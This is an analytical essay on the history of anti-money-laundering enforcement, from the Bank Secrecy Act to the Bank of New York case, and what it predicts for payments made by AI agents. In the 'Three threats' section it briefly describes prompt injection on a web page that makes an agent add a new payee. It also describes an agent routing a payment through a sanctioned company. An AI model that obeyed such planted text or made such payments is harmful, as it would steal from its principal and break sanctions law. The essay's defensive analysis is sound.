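# What anti-money-laundering enforcement history predicts about policing payments by AI agents

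## How money laundering is policed and how AI agents pay

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that the holder can spend them as if they were lawful. Textbooks divide it into three stages. In placement, the criminal gets the money into the financial system, typically by depositing cash in a bank. In layering, transfers through several accounts, companies or countries obscure the trail back to the crime. In integration, the money returns as apparently legitimate wealth, such as a house or a restaurant's takings. This model fits drug cash best. A fraudster whose victim sends a bank transfer can skip placement, because the money is already in the financial system.

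Businesses that move money see payments that governments mostly do not, so states have made them do much of the policing of money laundering. This began in 1970, when the US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, and states have since punished businesses that did it badly. A business with this legal duty is called an obliged firm. Obliged firms also look for breaches of sanctions and for terrorist financing, where the money may be lawful until someone spends it.

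AI agents have begun to pay for things. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Existing anti-money-laundering controls were designed when a person or a fixed program initiated each payment. Half a century of fines, prosecutions and settlements shows where those controls failed. How much of that history applies to AI agents depends on how the controls work and how the agents pay.

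### The chain of controls

Suppose a small company that imports ceramic tiles opens a bank account. The bank starts with customer due diligence, which means checking who the customer is, who owns it and what the account is for. The bank looks for the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company.

It then screens the company, its directors and its owner by comparing their names with sanctions lists, such as those of the US Treasury and the United Nations Security Council. It repeats the comparison when the lists change or a payment names someone new.

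Transaction monitoring begins once money moves. Software uses fixed rules or statistical models to search payments for patterns that suggest crime. If forty private individuals suddenly send money to a tile importer, the software raises an alert and an analyst looks for an innocent reason. If the analyst finds none, the bank files a suspicious activity report, a confidential account of what it suspects and why. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, which goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the United States and to the National Crime Agency in Britain.

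The bank also keeps customers' identity documents and payment records, generally for at least five years, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. If a customer or payment matches a sanctions list, the bank may have to freeze the money immediately. If the bank only suspects ordinary crime, it can decline a payment or close the account, but it usually needs a court order or a direction from the authorities to hold the customer's money for long.

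Each control depends on the ones before it. Monitoring looks for payments that are unusual for the customer, so the bank must first know what the customer does. A report helps the police only if it names a real person. Due diligence happens before any payment, sanctions screening usually while the payment is under way, and much monitoring hours or days after the money has moved.

Banks, money transmitters, securities brokers, casinos and crypto exchanges are obliged firms in most countries, and Britain and the European Union add lawyers, accountants and estate agents for some of their work. Ordinary shops are not obliged firms, although they must still obey sanctions law. The common standards come from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. It cannot fine anybody, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls that governments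 work hard to stay off. National bodies supervise firms. In the United States, FinCEN administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the federal banking regulators examine banks, the tax authority examines many money transmitters, and the Department of Justice prosecutes. Britain splits the work mainly between its Financial Conduct Authority and its tax authority. The EU has national supervisors and a new central authority in Frankfurt.

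### One purchase in three steps

Suppose the tile importer tells its AI agent to find last month's freight rates from Porto to Boston and spend no more than $50. The importer is the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, divides an agent's payment into intent, authorisation and settlement.

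In the intent step, the agent turns the instruction into a purchase. It searches, compares two data sellers and chooses the one that charges $32. At authorisation, a bank or a wallet checks that the payment can go ahead. It may consult a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable record of what the principal has allowed the agent to buy or pay. At settlement, the money moves and the seller's claim to it becomes final.

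Davidovic and Tourpe see a tension between the first two steps. An AI model is probabilistic, so the same instruction may lead to a different purchase tomorrow, while an authorisation rule has to give the same answer every time. The rule can therefore test only the conditions written into it. It can check that $32 is less than $50, but not whether the importer wanted this particular dataset, or whether the agent chose the seller on merit rather than because of instructions on a web page.

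*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the main weaknesses of current designs. It also adds an accounting stage after the payment, in which records tie each payment to the instruction behind it. This stage applies the record-keeping control to agent payments. Without it, an investigator could see that a wallet paid $32 but not why.

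How much time a control has to act depends on the payment method. A bank can decline a card payment, and the customer can dispute it afterwards, whereas a blockchain payment can settle within seconds. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes the usual sequence on x402, a protocol that attaches a crypto payment to a web request. The seller's server replies with a price, the agent sends the request again with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. No person reviews the payment during this sequence, so there is no obvious point at which to hold it or queue it for review.

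### Where the money sits

Which obliged firms can see the payment depends on whose money the agent can reach, and how.

In the most familiar arrangement, the agent uses its principal's card or bank account. The banks on both sides have anti-money-laundering duties. The principal's bank has checked the principal, and the merchant's bank, often with a payment processor, has checked the merchant. In the United States, the card network must also run an anti-money-laundering programme, which covers the banks it admits. None of these firms has necessarily checked the agent. The agent may hold a substitute card number that works only within set limits, as in the Mastercard scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, or it may log in as the principal.

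Banks dislike the login route. In September, Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks feared the agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. In October, CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. By November, large US banks were telling customers that they might have to bear losses from AI mistakes, according to Michelle (2026) in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*.

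A platform can instead hold the wallet. The principal pays money in, and the agent spends it under the platform's rules. In the United States, whether the platform is itself an obliged firm depends on its control over the money. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an analysis from the law firm Fenwick, that a tool that only carries out payments the user has already approved looks like plain software. A platform that holds or shares the wallet keys, pools customers' money, or can pause and redirect a payment looks more like a money transmitter, which needs state licences and must register with FinCEN.

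A regulator would want a platform to be able to stop suspicious payments, but having that ability may bring the platform under regulation. A company that would rather avoid the licences therefore has a reason to build a product that can't stop payments.

If the platform does count as an obliged firm, it is the one that knows the principal. If it pools its customers' money, its bank may see only one large account. Sometimes merchants can't identify the buyer either. *AI支付进入“ChatGPT时刻”？* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes an Amazon programme that listed goods from shops that had never joined Amazon, then placed and paid for orders on customers' behalf from anonymous email addresses.

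The last arrangement is the self-held wallet, a crypto wallet whose keys the user or the AI agent holds, rather than a company. There may be no obliged firm on the paying side. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) compares this with regulated finance, where someone must open an account and pass checks before software can act as a counterparty, whereas a blockchain address requires neither. Obliged firms may still be involved before or after the payment, such as an exchange that sold the crypto used to fund the wallet or one that converts the seller's takings into dollars.

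Hodge found that 99.6% of the value on x402 moved in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a crypto token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, in this case one US dollar. USDC's issuer, Circle, can freeze tokens at a given address, a power that nobody else involved in these payments has. The facilitator's position under the control test is less clear, and it would matter whether the facilitator can do more than pass on a payment that someone else has signed.

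### Three threats

"AI agents and money laundering" covers three different problems, and a control that works on one may do nothing for another.

The oldest case is the criminal principal, who knows exactly what the agent is doing and uses it as cheap labour. The agent can open conversations, split up tasks and send payments all night, and it doesn't get nervous as a person might at a bank counter. Customer due diligence exists to catch such principals, so the outcome depends mainly on whether an obliged firm has identified the principal correctly.

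A criminal can hijack an honest principal's agent, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. When the tile importer's agent opens a web page about freight rates, planted text could make it add a new payee. Due diligence on the importer doesn't catch this, because the importer is honest and passes every check, and its clean history makes the payment look less suspicious than it should. Someone must then launder the stolen money, so the receiving account matters as much as the paying one.

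US law has not settled who bears the loss when a consumer gives an agent access and the agent then makes a payment that departs from its instructions. Klungness and colleagues point out that Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, separates authorised from unauthorised payments, and that nobody yet knows whether such a payment counts as authorised.

The strangest of the three is the unasked offence, a crime that no one intended. The importer tells its agent to pay a supplier as cheaply as possible, and the agent finds a route through a company on a sanctions list. Laundering offences usually require that somebody knew or suspected where the money came from, so prosecutors may have no one to charge. Sanctions law is harsher, at least in the United States, where the Treasury can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge. A milder, related problem has already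 appeared. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported agents attempting transactions that the banks' policies forbid, though breaking a bank's policy is much less serious than breaking the law, and the customers may have asked for the transactions.

In practice, these three cases will be hard to tell apart. A launderer whose agent gets caught has an incentive to claim that someone hijacked it or that it came up with the idea itself. A record of what the principal asked for would settle the question, but many current systems keep that record poorly.

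### How much AI agents pay today

Not much, and less than many headlines suggest.

The best recent figure for ordinary shopping comes from Stripe, a payment processor whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to people's bank accounts. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same days in 2025, so the agents' share was around 0.05% if the total has not changed much. Stripe's head of economic research said the technology was three months old and that users seem to come back.

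Other counts also suggest that agents make few purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents at about one Black Friday order in 6,150. According to *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the head of the marketing group Accenture Song told a conference that agents' share of US purchases over the long weekend was below 1% and could reach 10% next year. 李 quotes a higher survey figure from the payment company Checkout.com, 3% of transactions in Britain and the United States in mid-2026. That figure counts transactions that "involve" an AI agent, which is probably a looser test than an agent placing the order.

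People use AI to choose what to buy, then make the payment themselves. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it with the transaction. Visa's chief executive said much the same in September, according to *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (PYMNTS, 2026).

China has the largest count of AI agent payments by far. Alipay announced more than 120 million payments through its AI Pay service in a single week of February 2026. Deep News' *Alipay's AI Payment Service Processes Over 120 Million Transactions* attributes much of the momentum to a giveaway of free orders that week. FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* puts the running total at 300 million by late May, which implies at most about 12 million a week after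 the giveaway, a tenth of the February figure. These are real purchases, but 李 notes that most are orders inside one large app, where the platform already knows the buyer and the seller. The chief executive of Ant Group, Alipay's parent, conceded in September that adoption was much slower than the industry had expected. When he and three other executives promoted AI payments on a panel at a Shanghai conference that month, he was the only one of the four who had ever made one.

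Crypto figures need the most cleaning. Hodge counted 198.9 million payments over x402 on three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. The share that came from AI agents is harder to estimate, because a scheduled script leaves the same trace. A loose test accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. The strict test attributed 0.6% of the $25.6 million to agents and the loose test 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over sixteen months. An agent that buys one service at one price would fail both tests, so the true figure could be higher.

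Separate work by the data firm Artemis supports the general picture. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which draws on that work, reports 109.6 million x402 payments totaling $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing tests and wash trades (money sent in a circle to inflate volume). Visa calls the average payment a fraction of a cent, but its own totals make it about 14 cents. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported $24 million with $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million after wash trades are removed. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies, so it had an interest in a higher figure.

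Artemis-style adjusted volume also fell 77% from a November 2025 peak of $5.15 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

Over one long weekend, Stripe alone saw at least ten times as much agent spending as the most generous estimate for x402 since its launch. So in the West, most of the visible money still passes through firms that already have anti-money-laundering duties, and self-held wallets are mainly a problem for later. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026, though the share was falling. These transactions look like layering, because in both cases money circles between wallets with one hidden owner. Anyone monitoring x402 for laundering will therefore have to distinguish it from a large number of fake but harmless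 transactions.

### Turning past failures into predictions

There are so few payments by AI agents to study that predictions about policing them must rely largely on history. The obvious risk is loose analogy, because almost any bank scandal can be made to resemble payments by AI agents. A stricter method is to identify the condition that made a past failure possible, check whether it holds when an AI agent pays, and then make a prediction that events could prove wrong.

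Banks have long treated anyone with the right password and device as the customer, and thieves exploited this with stolen passwords. AI agents may also sign in with their principal's details, so a correct login does not show who is acting. Banks responded to the thieves by monitoring behaviour, such as typing rhythm and time of day, and stopping activity that did not look like the customer's. A legitimate AI agent does not behave like the customer either. The prediction is that this control will block so many legitimate payments that most large US banks will offer agents a separate, registered way in by the end of 2028. The prediction fails if they still rely on bans and behavioural detection by then.

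Some conditions from past money laundering cases will not carry over to payments by AI agents. A launderer cannot bribe a teller if software handles the payment, and software with a firm spending limit may keep to it better than tired staff do. In such cases we should predict less trouble, though those predictions can also be wrong.

No method can remove the bias in the enforcement record, which contains only the failures that authorities found and chose to punish. Undetected techniques are missing, and a large fine may reflect a prosecutor's priorities as much as the harm done. Similarly, the lack of a major laundering case built on AI-agent payments would be weak evidence that these payments are safe from laundering, because they totaled only $20 million over the busiest shopping weekend of the year and authorities have had little to catch.

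## Reporting thresholds and the growth of suspicion reports, 1970 to 2004

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the US Treasury require reports of large cash transactions and decide what counted as large. In 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. A bank that took in or paid out more than that in cash had to send the government a form naming the customer, whether or not anything looked suspicious. The threshold has never changed. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

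A fixed reporting threshold makes it easy to check whether a bank obeyed, but criminals can easily avoid it by structuring, which means splitting a sum into payments that each fall below the threshold. Structuring is slow with cash. Depositing $1 million in lots of $9,900 takes 102 trips to a bank counter, which gives many tellers a chance to notice.

### The Bank of Boston case

For the first fifteen years, banks often didn't file the required forms. In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. It paid a $500,000 fine, then a record and about 0.04% of the unreported sum. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Senators Assail 'Abysmal' Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering*, the bank had also accepted $7.3 million in cash over four years from relatives of Gennaro Angiulo, whom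 officials considered the head of organised crime in New England.

The bank said it had misread a five-year-old regulation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*. The guilty plea concerned missing forms and did not establish that the $1.2 billion was criminal money. The bank then reviewed its books and found another 1,200 unreported international transactions, worth $110 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders*.

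Other banks were frightened into reporting more, and their cash reports rose from 68,218 in January 1985 to more than 270,000 a month within about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). Fines also rose, from the record $2.25 million that Crocker National Bank paid in August 1985 to a new record of $4.75 million for Bank of America a few months later (Los Angeles Times, *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*). Banks were now reporting transactions they should have reported all along, since nothing suggests that Americans had four times as much cash to deposit.

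This kind of failure happened because employees had to recognise a reportable transaction and fill in a form, and for years hardly anyone checked that they did. It should be rarer with AI agents, because software can compare each payment with the threshold automatically.

### From counting cash to judging customers

Until 1986, US prosecutors could charge a bank over a missing form, but money laundering itself was not a crime. The Money Laundering Control Act made it one that year and also made structuring a crime in itself. To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors must prove that the person split a payment in order to evade a report.

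Between May 1983 and July 1984 a customer named James McDonough visited the Bank of New England 31 times and each time cashed two to four cheques together. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but the total for each visit was always more, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* The bank filed no reports. In 1987 a federal appeals court treated each visit as a single withdrawal, which meant the bank had to add the cheques together. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* summarises the other half of the ruling, that a court can pool what a company's employees know. A bank can therefore break the law wilfully even if no single employee knew all the facts.

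Also in 1987, the Treasury adopted a rule requiring a bank to report several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

The American approach then spread abroad. In 1990, a year after its founding, the Financial Action Task Force issued its first recommendations, which asked governments to permit or require banks to report suspicions. A 1996 revision asked governments to require these reports.

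The United States introduced its own suspicious activity report in the same year, using a power that Congress had granted in 1992. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, an economic analysis of how governments police laundering through banks, explains that automatic cash reports were not enough because launderers knew the rule and worked around it. A duty to report anything "suspicious" has no published threshold for launderers to stay below, and regulators deliberately kept the word vague.

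Because the duty to report suspicious activity was vague, banks depended on knowing what was normal for each customer. In December 1998 four federal agencies proposed a "know your customer" rule that would have made banks find out where customers' money came from and what their normal transactions looked like, then watch for unusual ones. The Federal Reserve Board alone received over 17,000 comments, the overwhelming majority of them strongly opposed. The agencies withdrew the proposal in March 1999, citing public concern over privacy.

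Opponents had a decent argument. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *"Know Your Customer" as Incoherent Privacy Policy* objected that the government was lecturing private companies about personal data while arranging to collect more of it. But the opponents' victory was smaller than it looked. A month later, the American Civil Liberties Union (1999) told Congress that banks were still spying on their customers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which required banks to verify customers' identities and tightened many other rules.

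The same protest is likely if a government asks firms to profile AI agents' payments. A bank statement from 1999 showed a salary, a mortgage and some cheques, but a full log of an agent's purchases could show every article its principal paid to read and every question they paid to have answered.

### The bank's choice in Takáts's model

Takáts asks what a bank does when the law punishes it for failing to report a launderer but never for reporting an innocent customer. The model has one payment, one bank and one government. The bank can pay to monitor the payment and see a signal that is either high (probably laundering) or low (probably fine). The signal is right more often than not, but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine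 if the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report.

Everyone agrees that the bank should report a high signal. The interesting case is the low one. Let *p* be the chance that a payment with a low signal is laundering after all, *q* the chance that the government proves it without the bank's help, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. The bank stays silent only if

*p* × *q* × *F* ≤ *c*

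Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 innocent-looking payments is laundering, that the government would prove one in ten of those cases, and that a report takes $60 of staff time. If the fine for failing to report is $2 million, not reporting a payment costs the bank an expected $20, so it doesn't report. If the fine is $25 million, the expected cost rises to $250, and the bank reports every such payment, even though it is 99.99% confident that each one is lawful.

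At that point the reports are worthless as a guide to suspicion, because a bank that reports everything gives the government no way to tell which transactions it suspects. In the model, the government successfully prosecutes exactly as much laundering as it would if banks reported nothing, but the banks have still paid for the monitoring and paperwork. Takáts compares this with the boy who cried wolf.

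So fines work only within a certain range. If the fine is too low, a bank finds it cheaper not to monitor its customers and to pay the occasional penalty, and if it is too high, the bank reports everyone. Penalties for ordinary crimes, by contrast, generally deter more as they rise. The difference arises because the bank in the model is an honest informant, not the criminal.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of extra reports. The fee matters more now than it did in 2006, because banks limit their reporting to save money, and Takáts warned that better technology would make each report cheaper. If an AI model drafts a report for $1 instead of $60, the bank in the example starts reporting everyone once fines pass $100,000, rather than $6 million.

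### Evidence for and against

The American record up to 2004 fits the model reasonably well. FinCEN's fines for failure to report suspicions rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions with money laundering as the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", meaning that banks were filing reports regardless of suspicion because they thought it safer.

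This evidence covers only a few years in one country, and much else was happening at the time. After September 2001, investigators had other priorities. Suspicion reports can also help convict people of fraud or tax evasion, which a count of laundering cases would miss. Takáts's argument depends on the amount of laundering having stayed roughly constant, and the estimates behind that assumption are imprecise.

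The best contrary evidence comes from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections with reporting at banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure from the authorities therefore doesn't have to produce only low-quality reports. But an inspector can look at how a bank reaches its decisions, whereas the fine in Takáts's model depends only on whether the bank missed something. The model may therefore be right about fines, and the Italian result may show that inspections work better.

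The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing. American firms filed 4.8 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and also filed 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Investigators search the filings constantly, and FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in the year. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that 88.6% of the investigations its criminal branch opened had at least one filing about the main subject. But only 11.7% of investigations started from a filing. Nearly nine in ten of those started from a suspicion report and 9.2% from a cash report, so cash reports started about 1% of all investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants to abolish the whole system, misreads the IRS figures and gives 9.2% as the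 share of all investigations that began with a cash report.

A million pointless reports about other people do little harm when a detective is searching a database for a known suspect, but they are ruinous when the detective is reading reports to find a new one. Takáts's theory is about finding new suspects, while the government's figures mostly describe looking up known ones. The 88.6% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a filing can exist without having helped anyone.

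There is little direct evidence that the reports are useful. GAO found that between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in that period. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes an earlier audit, which found that agencies mostly don't record how they use any of the reports. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users who responded called the data valuable, but FinCEN acknowledges in a footnote that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show. In *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an interview by the law firm Adams & Reese, an IRS investigator asks for fewer and better reports.

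US policy has begun to move in the direction Takáts wanted. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule under which regulators would generally reserve serious action for "significant or systemic failures". Banks that don't expect to be punished for a single honest miss have less reason to report customers indiscriminately. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes FinCEN as conceding that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve proposed matching terms in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

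### False alarms when AI agents multiply payments

Because crime is rare, even a bank with perfect incentives can flag far more lawful payments than criminal ones. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a year, of which 1,000 are criminal. Its monitoring software catches 90% of the criminal payments and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. Then suppose AI agents multiply the number of lawful payments by a hundred and nothing else changes. The last row assumes that an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert and works 1,800 hours a year.

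| | Before AI agents | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful payments | 9,999,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Criminal payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 900 |
| False alerts | 99,990 | 9,999,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Analysts needed | about 9 | about 930 |

The software is as accurate as before, but an analyst who used to find one real case in every 112 alerts now finds one in about 11,000. Banks will raise the threshold for an alert or stop checking small payments rather than hire 930 people to review the alerts.

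These assumptions may be too pessimistic. Criminals will use AI agents too, and if their payments also multiplied by a hundred, the share of correct alerts would stay at 0.9%, although the bank would still need the extra analysts. The 1% error rate would also probably fall, because software can easily learn to ignore an agent that buys the same freight data from the same seller every hour. To restore the old ratio, the software would have to wrongly flag only one lawful payment in 10,000, which seems achievable for repetitive purchases but much harder for an agent that shops around.

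In Takáts's model, if lawful payments multiply by a hundred, each payment is about a hundred times less likely to be laundering, and the government has about a hundred times less reason to investigate one that nobody reported. Both effects shrink the expected fine. If the costs and harm per payment stay the same, the useful range of fines rises roughly ten-thousandfold, and a previously adequate fine falls below it. The bank's best choice is then to stop monitoring these payments. Cheap AI-written reports therefore encourage banks to report too much, while a flood of tiny lawful payments encourages them not to report at all. The net effect will depend on how much it costs to monitor each payment with software.

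### Whether aggregation rescues the thresholds

The prediction to test is that thresholds designed for human-sized payments lose their meaning when AI agents make many tiny ones. The $10,000 reporting threshold doesn't apply to AI agents, because it covers cash and they don't carry any, but other thresholds do. US banks must generally report suspicious activity of $5,000 or more, and firms must keep and pass on details of transfers of $3,000 or more. Firms also set minimum amounts in their own monitoring rules.

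These amounts are all far larger than the average payment on x402, the protocol for crypto payments attached to web requests, which is about 14 cents. Moving $10,000 at that size takes more than 70,000 payments. A person would give up, but an AI agent can make them in an afternoon, so structuring no longer requires the labour that once made it difficult.

Structuring looks suspicious because honest customers have no reason to do it. A tile importer can't easily explain forty cash deposits of $9,500, but its AI agent has a good reason to pay a data seller 4,000 times if the seller charges by the request. Software that treats many small payments as a sign of evasion will therefore routinely flag ordinary agents.

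Lower thresholds would not help much, and US regulators are moving away from them. On November 9, 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to cut the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). The plan would also have applied to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A 14-cent payment is far below either threshold. The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds for cash and suspicion reports, and allowances for customers a bank has known for a long time, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Knowing a customer for a long time gives a bank little protection if someone has hijacked that customer's agent.

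The law's 1987 solution, adding payments together and applying the threshold to the total, largely works where a single bank or platform serves the principal and can see all the agent's spending. Software can easily add up the 14-cent payments, so nobody has to judge them one at a time. This also fixes much of the false-alarm problem, since a firm that raises alerts about principals instead of payments has no more principals to watch than before. After the Bank of New England ruling, a firm with every payment in its own database would struggle to argue that it didn't know the total.

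Some payment systems combine many payments into one total. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo in which an agent puts money into a channel once, then pays for each request with a signed voucher that stays off the blockchain. Thousands of purchases can settle together. An outside monitor sees a plausible total but not what the agent bought, unless somebody keeps the vouchers.

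Adding payments together requires knowing which ones are related, and that was difficult even with cash. The aggregation rule covers both the person at the counter and the person for whom they act. Banks told GAO that identifying the person at the counter was especially difficult when that person wasn't a customer. Some banks recorded that person's identity for every transaction, some started at $500, and three large banks didn't ask below $10,000. Combining too many transactions also caused problems. One bank had reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators said that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and obscure the money trail.

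When an AI agent makes payments, the firm needs to know who the agent's principal is and which other agents, accounts and wallets that principal controls. It needs the same information about the sellers, since fifty sellers with one hidden owner can collect a large sum in small pieces. It has to add up payments over a period longer than the single business day in the cash rule, because an agent can spread its payments over several days. If the principal uses several firms, someone has to combine their records. US law lets firms share this information voluntarily, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicion reports in 2025 (1.4%) mentioned such sharing.

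With a self-held wallet, there may be no firm on the paying side to do any of this, and a principal can create a thousand wallets for almost nothing. In October 2026, FinCEN dropped a 2020 proposal for rules on such wallets, according to Pape (2026), *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*.

The prediction therefore holds for thresholds that apply to single payments, but not where one firm knows the principal and adds up the payments. If that is right, the first big American case of laundering through tiny payments by AI agents will involve many wallets or accounts, and no single firm will have identified their common owner. A case would count against this view if one firm knew that a single principal owned them all and missed the laundering only because each payment was small.

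## Correspondent banks and missing payer information, 1999 to 2018

Adding payments together works only if a firm knows whose payments they are, and in international banking it often doesn't. A correspondent bank makes payments for another bank, usually a foreign one, on behalf of customers it has never met. AI agents could create the same problem, because a payment may pass from a principal through two or three pieces of software and a payment platform before it reaches a bank.

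### What each bank can see

A bank in Antigua that wants to offer dollar payments but has no office in the United States can open an account with a bank in New York. When one of its customers sends $20,000 to a supplier in Miami, the Antiguan bank takes the money from the customer's account and tells the New York bank to pay the supplier from the Antiguan bank's own account. The Antiguan bank knows or should know the customer. Although the New York bank knows the Antiguan bank, its only information about the customer is what the payment message contains, so it can't judge whether $20,000 is unusual for that customer.

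A nested account adds a third bank. A small bank that New York banks would turn away opens an account with the Antiguan bank instead, and its customers' payments then go through the Antiguan bank's account in New York. The Antiguan bank knows the small bank but not its customers, and the New York bank may not know that the small bank exists.

*Correspondent Banking* (2001), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes Hanover Bank, which had a licence from Antigua but no business office or regular paid staff. It operated mainly from its owner's home in Ireland and had access to New York through an account that Standard Bank in Jersey held with Harris Bank International. Irish regulators did not know of Hanover's connection with Ireland, and Antiguan regulators never went there to inspect it.

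Banks like Hanover could not function without correspondents. One former offshore banker told Senate staff that offshore banks "would die" without them. A correspondent that asked hard questions could therefore have had a lot of influence over these banks.

### Bank of New York

The scandal that drew attention to the problem involved accounts that weren't officially correspondent accounts. In 1996 Peter Berlin opened accounts at a Bank of New York branch for two companies, Benex and BECS, with help from his wife, Lucy Edwards, a vice president of the bank. Over the next three and a half years, about $7 billion from Russia passed through them, according to the Department of Justice's *The Bank of New York Resolves Parallel Criminal Investigations Through Non-prosecution Agreement* (2005).

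A bank in Moscow sent payment instructions to a one-room office in Queens, where employees made hundreds of transfers a day using software that the Bank of New York had supplied. In effect, the Moscow bank had a correspondent account under somebody else's name. American Banker's *Couple Plead Guilty in $7B Laundering Case at Bank of NY* names two Russian banks behind the network, Depozitarno-Kliringovy Bank and Commercial Bank Flamingo.

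Some executives in the Bank of New York's retail division thought Berlin ran an import-export business, and nobody checked. But executives in cash management correctly understood that the companies only moved money for other people. The bank later admitted that it had made no effort to find out whether they needed a licence to do so.

Employees in cash management twice tried to have the accounts reviewed for money laundering. A manager in another division told them that the bank had no automated system for this and too many payments to review by hand. The accounts brought in more fees than any others at the branch.

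Berlin and Edwards pleaded guilty in February 2000. They admitted that the network existed partly to help Russians evade currency controls, customs duties and taxes. Prosecutors said it had also carried a $300,000 ransom to the kidnappers of a Russian businessman.

Prosecutors never charged the bank itself. In 2005 it agreed to pay $38 million over this case and an unrelated loan fraud. Fortune's *U.S. prosecutors refute Russian claim in suit against Bank of New York* (2008) reports a $14 million fine, presumably for the Russian case alone. That would be about 0.2% of the money moved.

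Regulators had already made the bank promise better controls in the Federal Reserve's *Written Agreement* (2000). That agreement was still in force in early 2002, when the bank's senior lawyers learned of the loan fraud, which they then failed to report for months.

### The questions US banks didn't ask

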